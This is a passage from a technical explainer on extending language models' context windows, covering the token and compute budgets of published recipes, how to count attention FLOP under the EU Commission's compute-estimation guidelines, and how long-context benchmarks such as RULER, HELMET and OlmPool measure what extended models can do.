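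Xu and colleagues reached the longest context with the fewest training tokens. They extended Llama-3.1-8B from 128K to one, two and four million tokens, training each version on a billion tokens. The longest run took 13 hours on 256 H100 chips. All three versions found a hidden number at every length tested, up to their maximum. On RULER, at lengths up to a million tokens, they averaged 78 to 79, compared with 61 for the original model. At lengths up to 128K, the four-million-token version's score fell from 88.3 to 84.2.

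The billion-token figure understates the training behind the four-million-token window, because Meta had already put the starting model through a long extension phase. Xu and colleagues point out that their model beats ProLong at 512K after training on 1 billion tokens, compared with ProLong's 41 billion, but ProLong started from 8K. A billion tokens also fills only about 240 sequences of four million tokens, which the researchers built by joining shorter documents. Above a million tokens, the only scores they break down by length come from a test in which the model searches for a hidden number.

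The startup Arcee kept its training short by using other methods to recover the performance lost in extension. *Extending AFM-4.5B to 64k Context Length* describes a series of runs of 0.25 to 1.3 billion tokens each, which took a model with 4.5 billion parameters from 4K to 64K. The model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell from 66.0 before extension to 63.3 after a run of 1.3 billion tokens. Arcee then averaged the weights of several versions and trained the extended model to imitate the original on short texts. The final version scored 65.0 on MMLU and 97% on needle tests at 64K. The whole project, including failed experiments, took about 700 H100 hours.

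### What large developers spend

Some large developers were using hundreds of billions of tokens to extend context windows as early as 2023. That year Xiong and colleagues at Meta extended Llama 2's window to 32K tokens by training it on more than 400 billion tokens, a fifth of what the model had seen in pretraining. Fu and colleagues wrote their paper partly in response to this.

Meta raised Llama 3.1's context window from 8K to 128K tokens in six stages. Each stage continued until the model's scores on short tasks had recovered completely and it solved needle-in-a-haystack tests perfectly at the new length. For the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, the six stages took about 800 billion training tokens.

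DeepSeek used less further training to extend V3. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes two phases of 1,000 steps each, the first at 32K and the second at 128K. Given the batch sizes, the two phases used about 126 billion tokens, or 0.85% of the pretraining total. They took 119,000 chip-hours, or 4.5% of the pretraining figure. For V3.1, about eight months later, DeepSeek trained at the same two lengths again on roughly 840 billion tokens, nearly seven times as many. The target was still 128K, so a longer window can't explain the increase.

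The table gives the budgets for models whose pretraining totals are well established. Where the papers report steps, the token counts follow from the batch sizes.

| Model and recipe | Window before and after | Extension tokens | Pretraining tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, position interpolation | 2K to 32K | 4.2 billion | 1 trillion | 0.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, YaRN | 4K to 128K | 2.5 billion | 2 trillion | 0.13% |
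| Llama 2 7B, Fu and colleagues' recipe | 4K to 128K | 5 billion | 2 trillion | 0.25% |
| Llama 2, Meta's own extension | 4K to 32K | 400 billion | 2 trillion | 20% |
| Llama 3 8B, ProLong | 8K to 512K | 40 billion | 15 trillion | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Nvidia's recipe | 128K to 4 million | 1 billion | 15 trillion | 0.007% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4K to 128K | 126 billion | 14.8 trillion | 0.85% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8K to 128K | 800 billion | 15.6 trillion | 5% |

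In the invented case from the first section, the extension uses 10 billion tokens after 15 trillion tokens of initial training, or about 0.07% as many. That is toward the low end of the range for the research recipes.

Most extensions described in technical reports from 2026 took a hundred billion tokens or more. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) gives 250 billion tokens, including short texts replayed to preserve existing skills, for a window of 131,072 tokens. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes extending the Swiss model Apertus from 8K to 262K in four stages of 50 to 63 billion tokens each, or 200 to 250 billion in all. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes 2,000 training steps on sequences of a million tokens, which used about 101 billion tokens.

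AMD extended Instella-MoE's context window in two stages, both at 64K. The first used a 100-billion-token mixture that the Allen Institute for AI had assembled for its Olmo 3 models. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists the mixture's contents as scientific PDFs, long web pages, synthetic tasks that require gathering information from a whole text, and good short data to limit forgetting. The second stage changed the mixture to recover mathematics, code and reasoning skills that can decline during the first.

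### Where "only billions" holds and where it fails

The claim holds up fairly well for simple retrieval. Several groups have extended models of 7 or 8 billion parameters to context windows of 128K tokens or more by training on 1 to 5 billion tokens, and the extended models got good or perfect scores on needle-in-a-haystack tests.

Fu and colleagues' recommendation doesn't hold for every model, though. *Think Twice* (2026) describes two models called Metis-1.6, which trained on 18 billion tokens of long documents to extend their context windows from 4K to about 164K tokens. Before this training, the first model found a hidden item at 131,072 tokens in 20% of cases. It reached 69% after 12 billion tokens and 67% after 18 billion. The second model reached 68% after 6 billion tokens and then fell to 66%. Its RULER score was 77 at 4K and only 39 at 128K. Both models trained on more than three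 times the tokens that Fu and colleagues recommend, and more training of the same kind had stopped helping.

The claim also fails for harder tasks, as the passage-ranking results show. ProLong needed tens of billions of tokens to do well across a range of them. That is still only 0.3% of the tokens used in pretraining, which supports the weaker claim that a training phase devoted to length can give a small model good all-round performance at 128K with well under 1% as many tokens as pretraining.

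ProLong's results also suggest that Meta's 800 billion tokens were far more than the minimum needed. Gao and colleagues say they used 5% of Meta's budget, and their model has the higher average score. The comparison is a little unfair to Meta, which reports the 800 billion for its 405-billion-parameter model and says only that it used similar recipes for the smaller ones. Gao and colleagues also used some of the HELMET tasks to help choose their data mix before comparing the models on them.

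Large developers spend much more, partly because they accept less loss on short tasks. Meta required complete recovery on these tasks at every stage, whereas Arcee accepted a loss of one point on MMLU. A company that plans to sell one model for all purposes can't easily accept such losses. Another reason is that windows have grown, from 32K tokens in 2023 to a million now.

Some of the training may happen only because developers lack a good rule for when to stop. The German-English model's developers stopped at 101 billion tokens because the loss no longer improved. But Fu and colleagues had shown that two models with nearly the same loss can differ widely in retrieval, so developers can't tell from a flat loss curve whether the model has learned to use its window, or whether it had already done so 90 billion tokens earlier.

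Another possible explanation is the supply of long documents. Gao and colleagues counted about 155 billion tokens of public text in documents of 64K tokens or more. Meta surely has more, but a phase of 800 billion tokens probably includes a lot of shorter text. If so, much of the phase is ordinary training at a longer sequence length.

### Phases that do several jobs at once

In many recent models, the extension phase is part of mid-training, a stage between pretraining and instruction tuning in which developers switch to better data and lower the learning rate. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a mid-training stage of about 1.9 trillion tokens that lowers the learning rate from the peak where pretraining left it, extends the window from 8K to 512K, and shifts the data toward long documents, reasoning and records of AI agents at work. The first step, at 32K, uses about 1.1 trillion of the tokens,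 and the steps at 128K and 512K are much shorter.

The smallest K2-Horizon model's learning rate had already come down by the end of pretraining, and its developers extended the context window in a brief separate phase of about 2,000 steps before the rest of mid-training. This suggests that most of the larger models' 1.9 trillion tokens served purposes other than extending the window.

Other developers combine the same jobs. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes a single learning-rate decay across stages at 32K, 128K and 512K, with agent records and question-and-answer pairs in the data. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports that Liquid AI's LFM2.5 models train on 2 trillion tokens at 32K and then 400 billion at 128K, and that both stages also bring in higher-quality data. In Apertus 1.5, most of the tokens in each extension step come from the data mixture of the preceding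 training stage. Those tokens would be reasonable training data for a model whose window stayed at 8K.

*ZGCM-1* (2026) breaks down its model's 600 billion mid-training tokens by document length, so the tokens used to extend the window can be counted in several ways. The mid-training stages have maximum lengths of 16K, 64K and 256K.

- Counting the whole of mid-training gives 600 billion tokens.
- Counting only the 64K and 256K stages gives 421 billion.
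- Counting only documents longer than 16K gives 112 billion.
- Counting only documents longer than 64K gives 31 billion.

The highest figure is 19 times the lowest. It is surely too high, because it includes training on mathematics and agent data that the developers wanted anyway. But the two lowest figures are too low. A model that trains only on long documents forgets other skills, so some of the training on short text should count as part of the extension. So should the second stage of Instella-MoE, which repairs damage that the first may have done.

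A cleaner method is to train two copies of a model on the same data, one at the old length and one at the new. Gao and colleagues did this on a small scale, taking their model after its 20 billion tokens at 64K and training it on 4 billion more at either 64K or 512K. They tested both versions at 64K. The passage-ranking score rose from 22.8 to 28.0 with the extra training at 64K and to 32.9 with the extra training at 512K, so about half of the larger gain came from length. On tasks that the model had to learn from examples in the prompt, the score rose from 70.6 to 78.8 at 64K and 79.2 at 512K, so almost all of the gain would have come without the extension. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for a phase of hundreds of billions of tokens, where it would be expensive.

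Extension compute is even harder to isolate when the attention mechanism also changes. DeepSeek moved from full to sparse attention in V3.2 by training further on long sequences. This reduced the compute needed to process long texts but left the window at 128K. DeepSeek then built compressed and sparse attention into the design of V4. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports pretraining on 32 trillion tokens for the smaller model and 33 trillion for the larger, after which both handle a million tokens natively. The report treats the long window as a result of pretraining, so there is no separate extension budget to compare with the others.

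## Counting the compute of an extension phase

An extension phase's share of the training tokens understates its share of the compute, because each token takes more compute in a longer sequence. DeepSeek-V3's extension used 0.85% as many tokens as its pretraining but 4.5% as many chip-hours. The usual formula for training compute leaves out sequence length, so an estimate for an extension phase needs a second term to account for it.

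### Six FLOP per parameter per token

Nearly all of a model's parameters sit in matrices that multiply the representation of each token. In the forward pass, when the model computes its prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two FLOP. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how the prediction error would change if each number in the network changed. For every matrix this takes two more multiplications of the same size. One gives the result for the matrix's inputs, so that the program can continue to the layer below, and the other gives it for the parameters themselves. The backward pass therefore takes four FLOP per parameter, and the total is six:

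training compute ≈ 6 × P × D

The 6PD rule estimates training compute as 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Most published estimates follow the version in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020).

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so P should count only these active parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters per token, so using the full count would overstate the compute by a factor of about 33. Kaplan and colleagues also leave the vocabulary tables out of P. The input table holds one list of numbers per vocabulary entry, and the program looks entries up without multiplying anything. In an 8-billion-parameter model with a width of 4,096 and 128,000 vocabulary entries, that table has about half a billion parameters,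 so including it inflates the estimate by about 7%.

### The attention term

Attention compares two tokens by multiplying numbers that the model has computed from the text. This multiplication uses no parameters, so the 6PD rule does not count it.

For each pair of tokens in each layer, the program multiplies a query by a key, which takes 2 × width FLOP across all the heads. It then multiplies a third list belonging to the earlier token, called the value, by that token's share of attention and adds it to the output, which takes another 2 × width. A token attends only to itself and earlier tokens (causal attention), so in a sequence of n tokens it has about n/2 partners on average. The forward pass thus takes 2 × layers × width × n FLOP per token. The backward pass takes twice that, so the attention term is:

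extra training FLOP per token ≈ 6 × layers × width × n

Adding the two parts gives a formula that is easy to use by hand:

training FLOP per token ≈ 6 × (P + layers × width × n)

Some authors count twice as much attention compute, which makes the attention term 12 × layers × width × n. Their count includes all n × n comparisons between tokens, even the half in which tokens would look ahead, which a program can compute and then discard. According to *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Kaplan's count fits causal attention, while widely used formulas by Hoffmann and colleagues and by Narayanan and colleagues include the discarded half. *Distillation Scaling Laws* adopts the causal count as closer to best practice, and *Reviser* (2026) also uses it, counting n(n + 1)/2 pairs instead of n². The causal count is the better default because efficient attention software skips the look-ahead half, but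 the larger count is right for a run whose software computes that half.

At short lengths, the attention term matters less for large models than for small ones, and hardly at all for the largest, because P grows faster than layers × width as models get bigger. *ForgeTrain* (2026), which counts each operation separately because the 6PD rule omits attention, puts attention at 18.8% of training FLOP for a half-billion-parameter model at 4,096 tokens. For Meta's Llama 3 405B, with 126 layers and a width of 16,384, the formula gives 4% at 8,192 tokens.

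Researchers who study context extension don't always include the attention term. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) covers Llama 2 models with context windows extended to as many as 131,072 tokens, but still estimates compute as 6PD.

### The 8-billion-parameter case

The invented model from the first section has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the same as Llama 3 8B. Their product is 131,072, which happens to equal the length of the new window.

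| | Pretraining at 8,192 tokens | Extension at 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter work per token | 48 billion FLOP | 48 billion FLOP |
| Attention term per token | 6.4 billion FLOP | 103 billion FLOP |
| Total per token | 54 billion FLOP | 151 billion FLOP |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 10 billion |
| Total compute | 8.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP |

Attention roughly triples the compute per token at the longer length, which brings the extension phase's share of compute to 0.19%. Using the 6PD rule for both phases would give 0.07%, the same as the extension phase's share of tokens. Both shares are tiny, so the practical conclusion is the same.

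The attention term matters more in estimating how long an extension could run before it made up a large share of the total compute. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, the European Commission treats whoever modified the model as its provider when that share reaches one third. A third of 8.2 × 10^23 FLOP is 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which allows about 1.8 trillion tokens at 151 billion FLOP per token. The 6PD rule would allow 5 trillion. By either estimate, the developer would need well over 100 times as much long text as the 10 billion tokens in the example.

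Counting the full attention matrix raises the compute share to 0.28% and lowers the one-third point to 1.2 trillion tokens.

These figures assume that every training sequence is a single long document. In practice the mix includes short texts, and when developers block attention between documents, good software skips the blocked comparisons. If 40% of the tokens came from documents of about 8,192 tokens and the rest from documents that filled the window, the compute share would fall to about 0.14%. The actual compute of an extension phase therefore depends on document lengths, which developers seldom publish in enough detail.

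### Larger models and longer windows

The next table applies the same formula to Llama 3 405B and to a window of 1,048,576 tokens. It assumes causal attention, a pretraining window of 8,192 tokens, and 15 trillion pretraining tokens for the small model and 15.6 trillion for the large one.

| Model and new window | Compute per token, relative to pretraining | Compute share of 10 billion tokens | Tokens needed to reach one third |
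|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 131,072 | 2.8 times | 0.19% | 1.8 trillion |
| 8 billion parameters, 1,048,576 | 16 times | 1.1% | 310 billion |
| 405 billion parameters, 131,072 | 1.6 times | 0.10% | 3.2 trillion |
| 405 billion parameters, 1,048,576 | 6.1 times | 0.39% | 850 billion |

Meta extended the context window of its 405-billion-parameter model using 800 billion tokens, or 5% of the training tokens. If all of them had been in sequences of 131,072 tokens, the extension would have used 8.2% of the training compute. The true share is between 5% and 8.2%, because the early stages used shorter sequences. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives a training budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is almost exactly 6PD for 15.6 trillion tokens, so the budget apparently leaves out attention.

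The last row of the table shows that, with full attention and a million-token window, training on Meta's 800 billion tokens would have taken about 31% as much compute as pretraining. A token budget that large developers already consider normal would then come close to the one-third threshold.

Meta's 400-billion-token extension of Llama 2 comes close to one third with a window of only 32K. The 7-billion-parameter version also has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. The extension's compute share is 20% by the 6PD rule, about 30% with causal attention, and about 39% with the full attention matrix. Meta was extending its own model, so the criterion for downstream modifiers would not have applied. If another company had done the same work, whether it exceeded one third would have depended on which of the two common ways of counting attention was used.

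### The Commission's estimation annex

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) end with an annex on how to estimate training compute. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has had the power to fine providers since August 2026. Providers may choose any method if they believe the estimate they report is accurate to within 30%, and they must document their assumptions.

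The annex describes two methods. The architecture-based method calculates the number of operations from the model's design, and for "some dense large language models" the Commission offers the 6PD rule as an approximation. For the rule to work, according to a footnote, the model's number of parameters should be "significantly larger than one twelfth of the number of tokens in the input context", which is supposed to make the context-dependent part of the compute negligible. The Commission cites Kaplan and colleagues for the formula.

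Their condition is different. It compares one twelfth of the context length with the model's width. In the standard design they describe, P is about 12 × layers × width², so the ratio of attention work to parameter work is:

(layers × width × n) / (12 × layers × width²) = n / (12 × width)

Attention accounts for little of the compute when the model's width is well above n/12, where n is the context length. Nothing in the derivation supports using the parameter count in this condition, and the Commission seems to have substituted it for the width.

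Replacing width with parameter count makes the test useless. One twelfth of 131,072 is about 10,900. A model with 8 billion parameters exceeds that about 700,000 times over, and would pass the footnote's test at any window well below 96 billion tokens. Its width is only 4,096, so it fails Kaplan's test. At 131,072 tokens, attention accounts for 68% of its training compute, which is not negligible. Llama 3 405B, with a width of 16,384, passes Kaplan's test at that length by only a factor of 1.5, and attention is still 40% of its compute. Kaplan and colleagues ignored the attention term because the models they mainly studied had contexts of about a thousand tokens and widths far above n/12.

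A provider who relied on the footnote's 6PD rule would report 4.8 × 10^20 FLOP for extending the 8-billion-parameter model, but the real figure is about three times that, far outside the Commission's 30% margin. The rule's error exceeds the margin at a context length of about 18,000 tokens for this model and about 59,000 for the 405-billion-parameter model. The margin should take priority because the accuracy requirement is mandatory and the formula is optional, so a careful provider would add the attention term. The 6PD rule is accurate enough for pretraining at 8,192 tokens, where its error is 13% for the smaller model.

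The compute share is one estimate divided by another, so it remains quite uncertain even when both estimates are within the margin. If both are off by 30% in opposite directions, a reported share of 20% could be 37% or 11%. Errors of this size don't matter for an extension with a reported share of 0.2%, because its true share would still be below 0.4%.

#### Counting chip-hours instead

The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the percentage of that speed they achieved. In one of the Commission's worked examples, 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips at an assumed 50% utilisation come to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The total includes attention compute without a separate calculation, because the chips run for longer when sequences are long.

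Gao and colleagues extended Llama-3-8B in two stages to produce ProLong, which allows a rough check of both formulas. Each stage used 20 billion tokens, so the 6PD rule predicts equal compute. The formula with attention predicts that the 512K stage should take 4.6 times as much compute as the 64K stage. The 512K stage actually took 5.5 times as many chip-hours. The attention term thus explains most of the difference, and lower efficiency at the longer length could explain the rest.

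The weak point is the assumed utilisation rate. Applying the Commission's 50% to ProLong's first stage gives 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP, about double the 2.0 × 10^21 from the architecture-based formula. Long sequences also tend to lower utilisation, because each one has to be split across many chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports utilisation of 41% to 43% for Llama 3 405B at 8,192 tokens and 38% at 131,072. Assuming a figure is therefore riskier for an extension phase than for pretraining.

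A measured utilisation figure may not be independent of the architecture-based count. Developers often calculate utilisation by counting a model's FLOP from its design and dividing by the FLOP the chips could have performed in the same time. If a provider then uses that percentage in the hardware-based method, the result is the architecture-based count again, including the developer's choices about how to count attention.

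#### What to include

The Commission's definition of training compute depends on whether a model has systemic risk, which the EU's AI Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP. For a model without systemic risk, such as the 8-billion-parameter model, training compute is the compute that directly contributes to changing the parameters. For a model with systemic risk, such as Llama 3 405B, it is the cumulative compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

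The difference can be large for context extension, because developers often generate synthetic long documents. Under the broad definition, the provider has to count the forward passes that produced any synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, including discarded samples. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and keeps 10, and all 100 count. Generating text takes only forward passes, and *Reviser* notes that generating a sequence token by token needs as much attention compute as reading it in one go. Generation therefore takes about a third of the compute of training on the same text. If a model generates its own long documents and the developer keeps one in ten, generating them all takes 3.3 times as much compute as training on the ones kept. Counting this generation would raise a 10-billion-token extension of Llama 3 405B from 0.10% to 0.44% of pretraining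 compute.

If synthetic data is public, the provider can leave out the compute used to generate it. So two developers could train on identical synthetic books and report very different totals, depending on whether someone had already published the books.

Recomputation, by contrast, increases the compute. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, called activations, which can fill the chips' memory on long sequences. Attention software saves memory by discarding the comparison scores and calculating them again. According to *Better Models, Faster Training* (2026), this makes the backward pass of attention take 2.5 times as much compute as the forward pass instead of twice as much, so the factor of 6 in the attention term becomes 7. For the 8-billion-parameter model at 131,072 tokens, this adds 11% to the total. Recomputing every activation adds a full forward pass,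 which increases the total by a third. The Commission says providers need not count recomputation that saves memory, which is sensible because it adds nothing to the model's abilities. However, anyone using the hardware-based method has to subtract it.

Other rules in the annex affect context extensions. When a developer averages the weights of several models, the compute that trained each of them counts, so Arcee would have to add up the runs it merged. It could leave out failed experiments whose only benefit was what its staff learned, and the training of the teacher model in distillation. A search for good rescaling factors, as in LongRoPE, is harder to classify. It apparently doesn't count under the narrow definition, because it changes no parameters, but it probably counts under the broad one, because it directly improves the extended model.

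### Cheaper forms of attention

These calculations assume that each token attends to every earlier one. Many recent models are built differently, so their attention term is smaller or grows more slowly.

With sliding-window attention, a token attends only to the last w tokens, and the attention term levels off at 12 × layers × width × w. If the 8-billion-parameter model used a window of 4,096 tokens in every layer, attention would take 6.4 billion FLOP per token at any context length, the same as full attention at 8,192. Information from tokens outside the window can reach a token only indirectly, through successive layers, so developers usually keep full attention in some layers. Using sliding windows in three quarters of the layers reduces the invented extension's compute share from 0.19% to 0.10%.

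Linear attention replaces the comparisons between tokens with a running summary of fixed size, so the work per token doesn't depend on length. The extension phase's share of compute then equals its share of tokens, 0.07%.

In sparse attention, selecting which tokens to compare also takes compute. *DeepSeek-V4* gives the settings of DeepSeek-V4-Flash in enough detail to estimate how much. The model has 43 layers and 13 billion active parameters. Nearly half the layers merge every four tokens into one entry, score all these entries with a small component called an indexer, and run the main attention on only the 512 highest-scoring entries. A similar number merge every 128 tokens into one entry and attend to all the entries. The first two layers use only a sliding window of 128 tokens, which the other layers also have.

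In a sequence of 1,048,576 tokens, these settings give the following averages for the forward pass:

| Part of the work | FLOP per token |
|---|---|
| Parameters | 26 billion |
| Attention as designed | about 57 billion |
| of which the indexer | about 44 billion |
| Full attention with the same heads | about 3,000 billion |

The design cuts the attention term by a factor of about 50, but attention is still about two thirds of the total compute. More than three quarters of that attention compute goes to the indexer, which selects the entries used in attention. The indexer scores one entry for every four tokens across the whole text, so its work per token keeps growing with length. Processing a token in a million-token sequence takes about three times the compute of the parameter work alone, compared with 18 times in the 8-billion-parameter model with full attention.

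Other sparse designs have a similar floor. *MassAlloc Attention* (2026) describes a method that computes every score and then drops the small ones. At a length of 32K, this left an average of about 1,070 of 16,000 possible partners. By the paper's formula, training this attention takes about a third of the FLOP of full attention. That share can't fall below about 29%, however few tokens the method keeps, because it still has to compute all the scores.

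DeepSeek's own comparisons are more favorable, partly because they give less weight to lower-precision operations. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that at a million tokens, the Flash model needs 10% of the compute per token that DeepSeek-V3.2 does, measured in equivalents of 8-bit operations. The indexer's 4-bit operations count for less on this measure because they take fewer resources to process. The European Commission wants all operations counted equally, whatever their precision, so the indexer's operations would count in full in a legal estimate.

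The 6PD rule can still undercount compute at long context lengths when a model uses sparse attention. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash at a million tokens, it would miss two thirds of the compute.

### The cost of using a longer window

Training counts leave out the compute and memory needed to use the longer window. The 8-billion-parameter model with full attention needs about 20 billion FLOP to write one token at the end of an 8,192-token text, and 85 billion at the end of a 131,072-token text. It also has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory, in what is called the KV cache. If the model shares keys and values between heads the way Llama 3 8B does, and stores each number in two bytes, the cache takes 17 gigabytes at 131,072 tokens, compared with 16 gigabytes for the model's weights.

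Developers of newer models have put a lot of work into reducing the compute and memory that long contexts need. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that increasing the context from 4K to a million tokens raises the compute for each generated token by only a quarter, though this figure gives low-precision operations less weight. The main part of the model's cache takes 890 bytes per token, or less than a gigabyte for a million tokens. DeepSeek says that reading the input still takes a lot of compute and that large caches still strain memory, because AI agents now send models so much text.

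For the invented model, reading a full 131,072-token prompt takes 6.6 × 10^15 FLOP. This is 44 times the compute needed for an 8,192-token prompt, although the text is only 16 times as long. Reading about 230,000 of these full-length prompts from users takes as much compute as the developer used for the entire extension phase.

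## What an extended model can do that its base could not

An extended model accepts long texts that its base could only receive in pieces, but how well it uses them depends on the task. At a million tokens, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scores 97.5 out of 100 on one exercise about a network of linked items and 79.4 on a harder one, according to the website Agentpedia's summary of the company's test results.

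### How developers measure long-context ability

Perplexity is the oldest measure and the least informative, because recent text is usually enough to predict the next token. A variant called LongPPL addresses this by counting only the tokens a model can't predict well without distant text. Bertsch and colleagues found that LongPPL closely tracked their models' scores on long-text tasks, while ordinary prediction error during the extension phase accounted for only 6% of the variation in those scores.

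The original needle-in-a-haystack test hides a sentence recommending eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park inside a long essay. A model can often find such a sentence by matching words from the question, so a perfect score doesn't show that it can combine two facts that are far apart in the document.

RULER makes the exercise harder with 13 synthetic tasks, such as finding several items at once or tracking a value through a chain of assignments. A program can generate these tasks at any length, which lets Subquadratic report a score of 92.6% at 4 million tokens. But the texts are artificial, and a model that does well on them may still do badly on real contracts.

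Developers often relied on needle tests or an arbitrary choice of tasks, as Yen, Gao and colleagues complained in *HELMET* (2024), and it was unclear whether the results carried over to real uses. The HELMET benchmark adds question answering, passage ranking and learning from examples in the prompt. But its recall tasks mostly require finding a few relevant pieces of information and combining them in a few steps, as Pham, Nguyen and colleagues point out in *LongHarness Bench* (2026).

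More recent tests involve more reasoning. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models independently, designed AA-LCR to resemble office work. The model has to combine information from different places in several documents totalling up to 100,000 tokens. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) describes 128K-token tasks on which several leading models did quite well. Their scores fell sharply when the researchers made the tasks harder in ways other than length.

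Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, tried to measure what makes one long-text question harder than another. They collected 6,550 questions about real texts of 32K to 256K tokens and computed three properties for each question:

- Scope is the share of the text that the model needs for its answer. The median was only 0.66%.
- Dispersion is the share of the irrelevant text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence.
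- Depth is the longest chain of steps that depend on one another. Deciding which of two films came out first has a depth of two, because the model can look up the two years independently and then has to compare them.

They tested four models and compared questions at the 25th and 75th percentiles of each property within the same task. Greater scope lowered the predicted score by 2.1 percentage points, greater length by 1.7, greater depth by 1.6 and greater dispersion by 1.1. Greater length lowered the score by 2.0 points when the evidence was spread out and by 1.1 when it was close together.

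The two-point decline on dispersed evidence is modest, though Qin and colleagues call it sharp. The lengths they compared within each task may have been fairly similar, so the result does not rule out much larger losses between 256K and a million tokens. The differences for scope and dispersion add up, however, and questions low in both scored 6.5 points higher than questions high in both, relative to the average for the same task and model.

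A needle test would therefore provide little evidence of how well the model handles the 300-page contract in the invented case. Finding that a notice period on page 12 contradicts a termination clause on page 290 is a task with tiny scope, high dispersion and a depth of at least two.

### Advertised and effective length

RULER (2024) found that most models had an effective context length of no more than half the advertised window. Windows have since grown to a million tokens, but many models' performance still falls well before the window is full.

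The table uses two tests. In MRCR v2, a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests, and the model has to reproduce the reply to a particular one. GraphWalks presents a network of randomly named items, and in its breadth-first search task, the model starts from one item and follows the links outward in several rounds. The Gemini scores come from R&D World, the Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scores from longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, and the GraphWalks scores from Agentpedia.

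| Model | Test | Score on a shorter text | Score at 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | MRCR v2 | 77% at 128K | 26.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | MRCR v2, eight requests | 91.9% at 256K | 78.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | MRCR v2, eight requests | 59.2% at 256K | 32.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | GraphWalks, breadth-first | 85.9 at 256K | 68.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | GraphWalks, breadth-first | 91.1 at 256K | 79.4 |

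A model's effective length depends on the minimum score one accepts. If the minimum is 75, Mythos 5 can use its whole window for breadth-first search, but if it is 85, the model's effective length is between 256K and a million tokens.

The size of a context window is not a reliable guide to how well a model can use it. Opus 4.7 accepts a million tokens, as its predecessor does, but scores less than half as well at that length. A new version can therefore lose much of its effective context length while its advertised window stays the same.

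The best models now do well on texts of up to 100,000 tokens. Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1* lists a top score of 88.7%, for Kimi K3. Subquadratic reports a score of 84.5% on this test for its own model, which has a 4-million-token window, compared with 84.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and 82.2% for Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5. The test covers at most a fortieth of that window, so the score is almost no evidence of how well the model uses the rest.

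Even at moderate lengths, the result depends on how strict the grading is. In Artificial Analysis' test on medical records, the best model answers 98.9% of questions accurately. But one of the leading models scores only 61.1% when a response must be complete and contain no claim contradicting the record. A doctor or insurer would probably care more about the stricter score.

### OlmPool: the same extension with very different results

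Most published extension recipes come from work on Llama models, so it was unclear whether they succeeded because of the recipe or the model. Bertsch and colleagues tested this with OlmPool, a set of 26 models with about 7 billion parameters each. All were pretrained on the same 140 billion tokens and extended with the same 10 billion. Only the architecture and a few training details differed, yet HELMET scores at 32K ranged from 29.9 to 56.4.

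Four design choices accounted for much of the difference. Each has a benefit elsewhere, and at least one well-known model family uses each of them:

- QK normalisation rescales queries and keys to a standard size, which makes training more stable.
- Grouped-query attention makes several heads share the same keys and values, which shrinks the KV cache.
- Sliding-window attention limits most layers to nearby tokens, which saves compute.
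- Pretraining on sequences of 4,096 tokens instead of 8,192 also saves compute.

Of the four design choices, normalisation mattered most. Replacing the normalisation scheme of Ai2's Olmo 3 with a simpler one raised the HELMET score by 6 points. Sliding windows and shorter pretraining sequences each reduced scores by only one or two points on average, but adding sliding windows to a model that already had grouped-query attention reduced them by about 9 points. The number of these choices present in a model explained 67% of the variation in scores, more than any other single predictor.

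The differences were much smaller on short texts. The table gives RULER scores after extension for the models with the highest and lowest HELMET scores.

| | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model on HELMET | 86.0 | 79.9 | 76.0 | 67.7 | 64.9 |
| Worst model on HELMET | 80.5 | 68.3 | 55.4 | 45.7 | 38.8 |

The gap between these two models grows from 5.5 points at 4K to 26 points at 64K. Someone who tested only short prompts would consider them roughly equal.

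Tests before extension were poor predictors too. The final pretraining loss explained 29% of the variation in the later HELMET scores, compared with 17% for the short benchmarks. Even HELMET, run at 8K before extension, explained only 32%. Part of this weakness is due to noise, because the models were at an early stage of training and scored very close together on short benchmarks. Changing only the random numbers at the start of training could shift a short-text score by more than half the range across all the models. Short tests might predict better among fully trained models that differ more from one another.

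Bertsch and colleagues extended three of the architectures with 1, 10 and 50 billion tokens, which ranged from 0.7% to 36% of the number used in pretraining. All three improved, but after 50 billion tokens the worst one still scored below what the Llama 3 architecture had reached after 1 billion. The amount of extension training is therefore a poor predictor of the ability it produces.

The gap also persisted when the researchers pretrained two of the architectures on up to 2 trillion tokens before extending them. It could still be smaller in commercial models, because those train on many times more tokens and the researchers compared only two architectures at this scale. Ai2's announcement of the results, *OlmPool* (2026), recommends a trial extension early in pretraining, while a developer can still change the architecture.

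### Whether extension unlocks an ability or adds one

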